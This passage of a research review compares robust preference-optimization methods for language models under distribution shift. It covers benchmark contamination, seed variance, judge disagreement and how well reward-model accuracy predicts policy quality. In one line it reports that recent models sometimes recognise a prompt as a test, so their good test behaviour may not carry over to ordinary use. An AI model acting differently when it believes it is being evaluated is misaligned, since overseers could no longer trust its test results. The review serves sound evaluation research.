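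### Whether the test is new to the model

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) trains policies on UltraFeedback and treats four public benchmarks, including GSM8K, as out-of-distribution because none of them appeared in that training. This definition ignores pretraining, whose data may have included the benchmark questions, their solutions or thousands of similar problems. The same doubt applies to Reddit posts and news articles, which are common in pretraining data.

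A preference test can still be useful in a domain the model saw during pretraining, because a model may have been trained on a million news articles without learning which summaries people prefer. But if the model learned the tested skill in pretraining, a high score after preference training may mean only that the training did little damage. A method that barely changes the model would then look robust.

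Instruction-tuned starting models add another unknown, because their developers have already trained them further, often on undisclosed data. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this by starting from models with only pretraining, whereas Jian and Yang used instruction-tuned ones.

New test questions are the best protection against memorization. Of the eight benchmarks in Jin and colleagues' main comparison, only LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was designed to resist memorization. Recent models also sometimes identify a prompt as a possible test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

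### Simulated and natural shifts

Researchers who propose a robust method often also design the shift on which they test it. Jian and Yang's benchmark has one test for each of TPO's three protections, plus a fourth that combines them. These tests show whether TPO works as expected from its theory, but they are weaker evidence that it will outperform other methods in use, because methods designed for other problems start at a disadvantage.

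However, these tests match TPO's ambiguity set less closely than it appears. Equal group proportions are a total-variation distance of 0.32 from the training proportions, but the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, so the test mix lies outside the set. Each protection also did not always give the best result on its corresponding test. When the researchers switched on one protection at a time in the small Qwen model, the prompt protection gave the highest average accuracy on both the preference and prompt tests, and the group protection led on the group test by only 0.1 points.

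Xu and colleagues' Emotion test fits the theory behind its method more closely. If the better text wins at most 73 percent of comparisons, changing $\alpha$ shifts the label distribution by at most 0.46 in KL divergence. A moderate KL ambiguity set therefore contains every preference shift in the test, although KLDPO can still only reweight existing labels. No KL set, however large, contains the shift from Reddit posts to news.

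A simulated shift still makes a drop in performance easier to explain, because if only $\alpha$ has changed, the change in preferences caused the drop. A natural shift changes many things at once, so it gives better evidence of whether a method works but makes it harder to tell why.

The best method can also differ between the two kinds of test. Dr.DPO ranked last of seven methods in Jian and Yang's simulated tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When they trained the same model on UltraFeedback and tested it on six public benchmarks, Dr.DPO had the highest average score of four methods, though it led TPO by only 0.2 points.

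## What direct comparisons under shift have found

Dr.DPO's move from last place to first, with the same starting model, is typical of the direct comparisons so far. Four studies from 2026 each trained several methods on the same models and data, then tested them under shift. Three of them included a method the researchers had designed: TPO (Jian and Yang), ShaPO (Yang and colleagues), and DRTO (Jin and colleagues). Karouzos and colleagues had no method of their own to favor, and they also varied how much training data came from the new domain.

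### DPO variants on the Emotion test

Jian and Yang compared TPO with DPO, Dr.DPO, WDPO and three versions of TPO that each keep only one of its protections. The version with only group protection amounts to group-robust preference optimization. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three random seeds. The shifted columns average the results under group shift, prompt shift, preference shift and all three together.

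| Method | Qwen 0.5B, no shift | Qwen 0.5B, shifted | Llama 1B, no shift | Llama 1B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.6 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.8 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 85.2 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

The researchers also ranked the seven methods on ten measures and averaged the ranks, with 1 the best and 7 the worst. On the Qwen model, WDPO had an average rank of 3.20, DPO 5.30 and Dr.DPO 6.50. On the Llama model, DPO did better than WDPO, with an average rank of 4.15 against 5.80, and Dr.DPO was last on every measure, for an average of 7.00. Xu and colleagues had found that WDPO did better than DPO under shift in their own version of this test.

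These ranks exaggerate the differences. Four of the seven entries are TPO or parts of it, and two of the ten measures involve no shift. WDPO's accuracy under shift was 1.4 points higher than DPO's on the Qwen model and 0.8 points lower on the Llama model. TPO beat WDPO by 1.2 points on the Qwen model, not much more than the variation between seeds.

TPO had the highest average accuracy in every test, but that lead is only partly evidence of robustness. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it led DPO by 5.2 points under shift and 5.3 points without it. Its lead was also no larger under shift on the smaller Llama model. On the Qwen models, its lead did grow under shift, from 1.1 to 4.0 points at 3 billion parameters and from 0.1 to 2.6 at half a billion. TPO therefore seems to have made the Qwen models more robust, but to have mostly taught the Llama models the original task better.

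The order changed again on Jian and Yang's six public benchmarks, where the 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 28.95 with Dr.DPO, 28.77 with TPO, 28.30 with DPO and 28.00 with WDPO. The best and worst averages differ by less than one point, so this is weak evidence for any order. The largest difference was on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, where WDPO scored 47.9 and TPO 53.0. Most of TPO's improvement on an 8-billion-parameter model also came from IFEval, where the best of three radii raised the score from 75.4 to 79.6.

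### ShaPO's worst case over weights

The methods on the Emotion test change how training treats the data. Yang and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a policy can be fragile in another way: a small change to its weights may raise the loss sharply. ShaPO therefore minimizes the worst loss near the current weights $\theta$,

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

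where $L$ is a preference loss such as DPO's and $\epsilon$ may change only weights closely tied to safety.

ShaPO finds those weights by training a linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers using the hidden states of the model's last layer, which gives a direction in hidden-state space. Each neuron adds a vector to the hidden state when it is active, and ShaPO selects the 1 percent of neurons whose vectors line up best with that direction. In a preliminary test, disturbing fewer than 0.5 percent of the neurons accounted for over 80 percent of the worst-case rise in loss.

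At every fifth training step, ShaPO computes the gradient $g$ for the selected weights and temporarily moves them by $\rho g/\lVert g\rVert$, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient for all the weights at this higher-loss point and applies it to the original weights. ShaPO trains normally on the other steps because this procedure requires two passes through the network.

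For a small radius, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$L(\theta)+\rho\lVert g\rVert+\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature of the loss along the selected weights. Suppose two policies have the same training loss and a gradient of zero, but curvatures of 2 and 20. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss is 0.01 higher than the training loss for the first policy and 0.10 higher for the second, so ShaPO favours the first.

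The middle term resembles the gradient penalty from Wasserstein training, but its gradient measures sensitivity to the weights rather than to the examples. ShaPO therefore has no ambiguity set of data distributions. Its theorem concerns new examples from the training distribution, so only experiments can show whether flatter solutions remain robust when the domain changes.

### Unsafe answers on outside benchmarks

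Yang and colleagues included two versions of ShaPO in their tests with PKU-SafeRLHF and four outside benchmarks. ShaPO-T uses only the preference labels, and ShaPO-R uses a reward model. The table gives the percentage of answers graded unsafe, averaged over the two safety classifiers. The first column of results uses test requests from the training collection, and the other three use outside benchmarks.

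| Method | Llama 8B, training collection | Llama 8B, outside | Qwen 7B, outside | Pythia 2.8B, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 30.7 | 30.7 | 21.3 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 20.5 | 22.9 | 14.4 | 41.2 |
| IPO | 20.2 | 20.4 | 14.0 | 42.6 |
| rDPO | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 39.7 |
| Dr.DPO | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 23.9 |
| ShaPO-T | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.7 |
| ShaPO-R | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 6.9 |

Results differed widely between methods. On the Llama model, DPO gave about eleven times as many unsafe answers as Dr.DPO. cDPO, which weakens DPO's update on each preference pair, did worse than DPO. rDPO, which strengthens that update, did far better than DPO.

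However, no method's unsafe rate on the Llama model changed by more than 2.4 points between the training collection and the outside benchmarks, and the methods finished in the same order on both. The same is true of the Qwen model, except that DPO and IPO, which were within a point of each other, swapped places. Moving to new harmful requests therefore had little effect on safety, and the experiment mainly shows which methods learned to avoid unsafe answers. It included no harmless requests, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from refusing too often.

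In the table, the unsafe rate falls from 22.9 to 0.7 percent with ShaPO-R. In an ablation, the researchers added the components one at a time and found that most of this drop came from something other than the new objective. They built ShaPO-R on both DPO and Dr.DPO, presumably by applying each method's weighting to the loss from the reward model.

| Components, Llama 8B | Built on DPO | Built on Dr.DPO |
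|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 22.9% | 2.1% |
| With the reward model | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| With the reward model and worst-case weights | 11.1% | 0.7% |

The version of ShaPO-R built on Dr.DPO matches the ShaPO-R result in the main comparison. Of the 22.2-point gap between DPO and ShaPO-R, switching to Dr.DPO accounts for 20.8 points, the reward model for 0.8, and the new worst-case term for 0.6. When built on plain DPO, ShaPO-R still gave unsafe answers 11.1 percent of the time, far more often than ordinary Dr.DPO.

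ShaPO-T also seems to depend on Dr.DPO. When Yang and colleagues added the worst-case term to DPO without a reward model, applying it to selected neurons lowered the unsafe rate only from 22.9 to 20.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent in the main results. Applying the term to randomly chosen neurons gave 22.7 percent, and applying it to all the weights gave 21.0 percent, only 0.8 points worse than using the selected neurons. The tables have no error ranges, and on HarmBench, one of the four outside benchmarks, a difference of half a percentage point appears to be a single answer.

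The worst-case term in ShaPO-T may matter more for weaker models. The Pythia model gave unsafe answers 23.9 percent of the time after training with Dr.DPO, and 7.7 percent after training with ShaPO-T without a reward model. If ShaPO-T was built on Dr.DPO there too, the worst-case term accounts for this drop of about two thirds. The detailed ablations covered only the Llama model, which had few unsafe answers left to remove. Training that model took 89 minutes with ShaPO-T, compared with 46 for DPO and its variants.

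### DRTO beside ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues compared DRTO mainly with reinforced token optimization (RTO), the method it extends. They also tested DAPO and FlowRL, two other recent reinforcement learning methods, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first four tests use a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and LiveCodeBench uses a Qwen model of the same size. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

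| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.4 | 63.6 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 40.54 |
| DPO | 73.9 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 24.13 |
| PPO | 73.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 37.84 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 37.84 |
| DAPO | 78.0 | 64.0 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 40.93 |
| FlowRL | 75.9 | 66.0 | 19.2 | 28.8 | 39.96 |
| KL-DRTO | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 40.54 |
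| χ²-DRTO | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 | 39.96 |

KL-DRTO scored 40.54 on LiveCodeBench, 2.7 points above RTO but the same as the supervised fine-tuned model before any preference training. The coding experiment started from a policy trained with DPO, which had reduced the fine-tuned model's score to 24.13. RTO recovered most of that loss, and KL-DRTO recovered all of it. The scores fit a test of 518 problems, so KL-DRTO solved 14 more problems than RTO and two fewer than DAPO.

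The mathematics results are better evidence for the method. Supervised fine-tuning was well behind on GSM8K, and χ²-DRTO had the highest scores on GSM8K and MATH-500. Across all eight tests in the study, only χ²-DRTO never scored below RTO. FlowRL matched or beat RTO on all five mathematics and science tests, although Jin and colleagues write that only the two DRTO versions never fell below RTO on them. DRTO took about 1.2 times as long to train as RTO, compared with 3.6 times for DAPO and 4.9 times for FlowRL.

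On the mathematics and science tests, DRTO's gains over RTO did not grow with the size of the shift. χ²-DRTO's largest gain, 5.5 points, came on the English GSM8K questions, which the researchers consider closest to the training data. It gained 0.8 points in Spanish and 1.0 on GPQA. When the researchers trained on GSM8K itself, both versions of DRTO scored slightly below RTO (79.8 and 80.1, compared with 80.2).

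The effect of the χ² reweighting also depended on the algorithm it was added to. When the researchers added it to ordinary PPO, without RTO's rewards for individual tokens, accuracy rose from 73.2 to 77.4 percent on GSM8K but fell from 17.0 to 14.2 percent on MATH-500. Within DRTO, reweighting whole answers instead of spans gave 18.6 percent on MATH-500, so nearly all of DRTO's gain on that benchmark depended on dividing the answers into spans. With only one training run per setting, some of these differences could be chance.

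### Five objectives in three new domains

Karouzos and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with five preference objectives, none designed for distribution shift: DPO, PPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO), and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. ORPO combines imitation of the preferred answer with a preference term and has no reference policy. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average.

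The table gives win rates against human-written summaries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first two columns of results, the model learned only from Reddit posts. In the last, it learned from synthetic data about news articles. A larger "teacher" model summarized each article, and the researchers labelled its summary as better than the original human one. Supervised fine-tuning used only the teacher's summaries.

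| Method | Trained on Reddit, tested on Reddit | Trained on Reddit, tested on news | Trained on synthetic news data, tested on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 83.4% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 82.4% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Group relative policy optimization | 62.6% | 58.8% | 80.2% |

With Reddit data alone, the choice of objective mattered a lot. DPO was far ahead on Reddit posts, scoring 27 points higher than group relative policy optimization, but it did no better than that method on news. PPO had the highest news score, 59.7 percent, but only after its performance on Reddit posts had fallen.

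Synthetic news data raised the news win rates by 20 to 47 points and narrowed the gap between the best and worst objectives in the table from 23 points to 5. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't compare answers, went from nearly the worst method to the best. On this task, suitable data for the new domain mattered more than the choice of objective.

The change from engineering to cooking questions was a milder test. Before any preference training, the Llama model's answers beat the human answers on 61.4 percent of the cooking questions. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on engineering answers left this win rate at 61.5 percent, while DPO with synthetic cooking data raised it to 75.5 percent. Under the judge that penalized the wrong kind of expertise, the policy trained with synthetic cooking data had a win rate of 79.0 percent.

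On safety, fine-tuning on cybercrime requests did little to prevent harmful answers to requests about violence. With group relative policy optimization, 39.5 percent of answers to the violence requests were safe when the reward model was trained on cybercrime data, compared with 95.6 percent when it was trained on synthetic violence data. An OLMo model fine-tuned on synthetic data also answered 95.6 percent of the violence requests safely, but further training with DPO on the synthetic pairs lowered this to 63.1 percent. KTO and ORPO did not cause a similar drop.

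### What synthetic data from the new domain adds

A policy trained on synthetic news summaries may do well because the data match the new domain, or because the teacher writes summaries the judge rates highly. To separate these explanations, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarize Reddit posts.

| Training data | Fine-tuning, Reddit | Fine-tuning, news | DPO, Reddit | DPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
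| Original Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Synthetic Reddit data | 72.4% | 44.2% | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Synthetic news data | 95.7% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 78.5% |

The teacher's Reddit summaries improved the news win rate by 8 points for fine-tuning and 5 for DPO, and its news summaries added another 39 and 16. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from matching the domain. The Reddit results cast doubt on this, because synthetic news data gave a higher win rate than synthetic Reddit data even for summarizing Reddit posts, by 23 points for fine-tuning. The two datasets must therefore differ in something besides their subject, such as the quality or style of the summaries. Domain match probably helped, but this experiment does not show by how much.

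Other results suggest the approach is practical. With a tenth of the synthetic data, the news win rate was 83.7 percent for fine-tuning and 77.1 percent for DPO, about as high as with all of it. Human-written news summaries without preference labels also helped, and using them requires no teacher. Fine-tuning on these summaries, then on Reddit summaries, and then applying DPO to the Reddit preferences gave a news win rate of 65.6 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without the news data. Fine-tuning on news before Reddit gave 56.4 percent on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2 percent.

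The drawback of the synthetic data was repetitive writing. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between them. Fine-tuning on Reddit data gave a diversity of 0.46, and adding DPO lowered it to 0.24. With synthetic news data, diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for DPO, KTO and ORPO, so the 16 summaries of each text were nearly the same. Group relative policy optimization was the best compromise in the study, with a diversity of 0.25 and a news win rate of 80.2 percent on the synthetic data. Low diversity may be harmless or even useful in news summaries, but it would be a serious fault in a model that helps people write fiction.

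All of this requires the developer to know the new domain in advance and have prompts from it. The robust methods are meant for cases where that is impossible. Karouzos and colleagues tested none of them, so their results do not show how much of the drop from Reddit to news a robust objective could have prevented without new data.

### The rankings side by side

The next table lists the methods in order for each of the main tests, leaving out the reduced versions of TPO.

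| Test and model | Order, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Emotion test, Qwen 0.5B | TPO, WDPO, DPO, Dr.DPO |
| Emotion test, Llama 1B | TPO, DPO, WDPO, Dr.DPO |
| General benchmarks, Llama 1B | Dr.DPO, TPO, DPO, WDPO |
| Outside safety benchmarks, Llama 8B | ShaPO-R, ShaPO-T, Dr.DPO, rDPO, IPO, DPO, cDPO |
| Reddit to news, Llama 8B | PPO, group relative policy optimization, DPO, KTO, supervised fine-tuning, ORPO |

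Dr.DPO ranks last in both of Jian and Yang's Emotion tests but first on the general benchmarks. On Yang and colleagues' safety benchmarks, it beats DPO and trails only the two versions of ShaPO, at least one of which is built on Dr.DPO. A developer choosing between Dr.DPO and DPO could therefore decide differently depending on which of these results they read. The order of WDPO and DPO also reverses between the two Emotion tests, which differ only in the model used.

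A fifth comparison adds another conflict. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. They compared supervised fine-tuning, PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO and best-of-16 selection, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The judge's verdicts matched human verdicts 81 percent of the time overall and 98 percent on safety. Unlike the unsafe rates for ShaPO, their safety score also penalizes refusals of harmless requests.

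Janiak and colleagues found that PPO and DPO were the safest methods, but in Karouzos and colleagues' safety test, PPO was the only method that did not exceed 95 percent on the Llama model with synthetic data. The two studies agree more on the weakest methods. Janiak and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning gave the least factual answers under shift and that ORPO's safety fell sharply, and the same two methods ranked lowest in Karouzos and colleagues' transfer from Reddit to news.

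None of the five comparisons includes KLDPO, χPO or an ensemble of reward models. No published study appears to test ensembles, pessimistic objectives and worst-case training over data together. Barla and colleagues come closest for the first two, comparing χPO with PEPO, which is both an ensemble and a pessimistic method. No one has tested whether PEPO would also beat WDPO or TPO after a change in prompts or preferences.

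## Why the rankings disagree and what a fair comparison needs

Several of the conflicting rankings, such as the order of WDPO and DPO on the Emotion test, depend on gaps of less than two points, which chance alone can produce. Unequal tuning, indirect measures and unreliable judges can account for larger gaps.

### How much chance explains

Suppose two policies rank the same 1,000 preference pairs, one with 85 percent accuracy and the other with 84 percent. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gap between them would have a standard error of 1.6 points if the policies had ranked different pairs. Using the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs that exactly one policy ranks correctly affect the gap. If there are 100 of these, the one-point lead is a split of 55 to 45, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 37 percent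 of the time. Detecting a true one-point lead four times out of five would require about 7,800 pairs.

The same method produces a different policy with each random seed, and adding test pairs cannot remove this variation. Li (2026) measured it in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a study of about 240 training runs. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each, using the model's own solutions to GSM8K problems as preference data. With plain DPO, the model solved an average of 49.8 percent of new GSM8K problems, and the standard deviation between seeds was 2.3 points.

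None of the 19 variants significantly beat plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. Without a correction, 19 independent comparisons between equally good methods would produce at least one false positive 62 percent of the time. Only SimPO, which has no reference policy, differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

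The variants included four that limit the margin or claim some kind of robustness.

| Variant | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.06 |
| RobustDPO | 50.9% | +1.1 | 0.44 |
| cDPO | 50.7% | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| RDPO | 46.8% | −3.0 | 0.08 |

Li labels RobustDPO as distributionally robust and says RDPO adds a robust divergence penalty. RDPO therefore appears to differ from the similarly named correction for mislabelled pairs. The 20 methods did not include WDPO, KLDPO, Dr.DPO, TPO or χPO.

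These results are only limited evidence that the methods perform equally well. A variant whose results varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected significance test, and ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did not pass. For RobustDPO and cDPO, the 95 percent intervals run from about −2 to +4 points, so a useful gain is still possible. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so there was no distribution shift for the robust variants to handle.

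Li states that five seeds give an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, detecting that difference would take about 80 seeds per method, even without the correction. Elsewhere in the study, three DPO runs on the same model had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, which would require about seven seeds per method. A few runs are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many more a study needs.

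A software fault can hide the variation between seeds. Li's training program did not pass its seed to the PyTorch component that sets the order of the data, so every run used the same order. Three DPO runs with different seeds all scored 51.18 percent. After Li corrected the fault, three new runs averaged 49.08 percent. Other studies that report almost no variation between seeds may have the same problem.

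A pilot experiment by Afrin and Shihab shows how little three seeds can establish. They compared two ways of choosing prompts for DPO, and one scored higher with all three seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 on the judge's scale. Three differences have only eight possible combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value from an exact test cannot be lower than 2/8, or 0.25. Testing each policy on more prompts would not lower this minimum, because prompts answered by the same policy are not independent repetitions of the training.

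### Tuning, model size and answer format

Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight methods with the same search over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$, so the researchers added one to each. On Reddit summaries, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, to 87.2 percent. The other seven methods, including DPO and IPO, finished between 90.2 and 92.6 percent. With 500 test posts, each of these seven figures has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the seven methods were practically tied.

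A difference remained on general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, whose losses depend on the gap between the two answers' scores, won 19.0 to 21.5 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. The other four methods, which push each answer's score up or down separately, won 13.5 to 17.3 percent. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one separates the results best, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed.

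This distinction cannot explain the conflicting rankings of DPO, WDPO, Dr.DPO and TPO, because their losses all depend on the gap. If anything, it suggests that these methods would perform similarly when well tuned and tested without distribution shift. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not examine distribution shift, so a robust method could still have an advantage under it.

Model size can reverse a ranking completely. In Li's experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, those trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 54.4 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 49.1 percent for DPO and 38.7 percent for SimPO. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8 percent, DPO 83.9 percent and supervised fine-tuning 76.4 percent. Most experiments on robust methods used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, so their rankings may not hold for larger ones.

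Much of this reversal depends on how the scoring program extracts answers. The scores above count an answer as correct only if it appears in the required format. A more lenient program, which looks for the number anywhere in the text, raises the fine-tuned model's score at 7 billion parameters by 3.9 points but lowers SimPO's by 4.9, presumably because the program sometimes picks up the wrong number. SimPO then scores about 80.9 percent and the fine-tuned model 80.3 percent, so SimPO's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6.

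The choice of method also mattered much less on MATH, a set of 5,000 problems harder than those in GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these scores can't reliably rank the methods. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly within the training distribution.

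On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. Training on GSM8K apparently changed little beyond GSM8K performance, so these tests cannot rank the methods. When training does carry over, the choice of method can matter a great deal. In Karouzos and colleagues' move from Reddit posts to news, the best and worst objectives differed by more than 20 points.

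### What reward-model accuracy predicts

Much of the evidence for robust reward models is their accuracy on preference pairs, but developers care about the quality of the policy trained with a reward model. Three studies measured how closely the two are related.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

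Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. Each in turn served as the gold model for the other nine. For each pairing, the researchers optimized one policy against the gold model, $\pi_{\text{gold}}$, and one against the imperfect model, $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$, and computed

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

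where $J$ is the average gold reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the starting policy has a gold reward of 2 and the two optimized policies reach 5 and 6, the imperfect reward model has delivered three quarters of the possible gain.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label answers from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then trained a separate copy of the Llama model with DPO on each set of labels. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

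| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |

Accuracy is informative, especially for best-of-n selection, but too imprecise to rank reward models with similar scores. With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes for these models. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average score did, which is a reason to report worst-group accuracy for reward models too.

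PPO results depend heavily on how well the reward model matches the policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. But some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

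A shift in prompts can also weaken accuracy as a predictor. When Wen and colleagues reworded a growing share of the prompts used to measure accuracy, its correlation with PPO results declined steadily. The correlation with best-of-n results was less sensitive to rewording.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but policy training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can therefore be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if its scores are too close together.

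Take a policy that gives only two answers, the better one with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their scores. The policy's average reward rises with $\theta$ at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

When both answers are equally likely, the rate is 0.25 for a reward difference of 1 and 0.005 for a difference of 0.02. Training is 50 times slower with the smaller difference, even though the reward model ranks the answers correctly in both cases. Putting all reward models on a common scale does not always fix this, because a reward model may use most of its range to separate good answers from gibberish that the policy never writes, leaving only small differences between the answers it does write.

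Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy learned from reward models trained on different mixtures of its own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM was the gold model, and the last row of the table shows a version of it with the same rankings but smaller differences between scores.

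| Reward model | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy, policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Gold model, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The two accuracy columns rank the first three rows in opposite orders, so a benchmark made from other models' answers would rank highest the reward model that is least accurate on this policy's answers. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one that the researchers built to make this point. When they tried four public reward models on several starting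 policies, the best one to train with also depended on the policy.

Reward model accuracy matters more as training continues. Policies trained on imperfect reward models improved quickly at first, but their gold reward levelled off sooner and could then decline. A short comparison may therefore favour a different reward model than a longer one would.

The same effect could distort comparisons of pessimistic methods. A penalty that brings the scores of common answers closer together also slows training, so the policy may avoid overoptimization only because it has moved less. Researchers can check for this by comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the reference policy and by plotting quality over the whole run.

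### Judges that disagree with each other

Two studies can rank the same policies differently because they use different judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as judges, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral, using eight answers to each prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other.

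If the scores are normally distributed, these correlations mean that the judges would put two random answers in the same order 64 percent of the time on mathematics and 43 percent of the time on open-ended prompts, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance.

In mathematics, a program can check which judge is right. Among problems with at least one correct attempt, one judge gave its highest score to a correct answer 73 percent of the time and the other 66 percent. Open-ended prompts, which preference training usually relies on, have no such check. The disagreement is probably smaller for the large language models that grade most published comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues' judge, for instance, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

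A second judge can do more than reveal disagreement. Suppose researchers want to know the variance of a reward model's error $e$, but can measure quality only through judges with their own errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Measured against one judge, the error appears to be $e-\eta_1$, and its variance includes the judge's variance too. If all the errors average zero and are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-\eta_1)(e-\eta_2)\big] = \mathbb{E}[e^2],$$

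because every other term averages zero. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and judges whose errors had a variance of 1, a single judge gave an estimate of 1.626 and the pair gave 0.623.

The correction fails if the judges make the same mistakes, as members of a reward-model ensemble often do. Errors are more likely to be independent with human ratings or with answers that a program can verify.

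### Settings chosen on the test

The best radius for worst-case training depends on the test. In Mandal and colleagues' DPO experiments, training with the radius that worked best on MT-Bench gave slightly worse results than ordinary DPO on HHH-Alignment.

A radius chosen on the shifted test data no longer protects against an unknown shift, because choosing it requires labels from the new distribution. A fair comparison would be against ordinary DPO trained on some of those labels.

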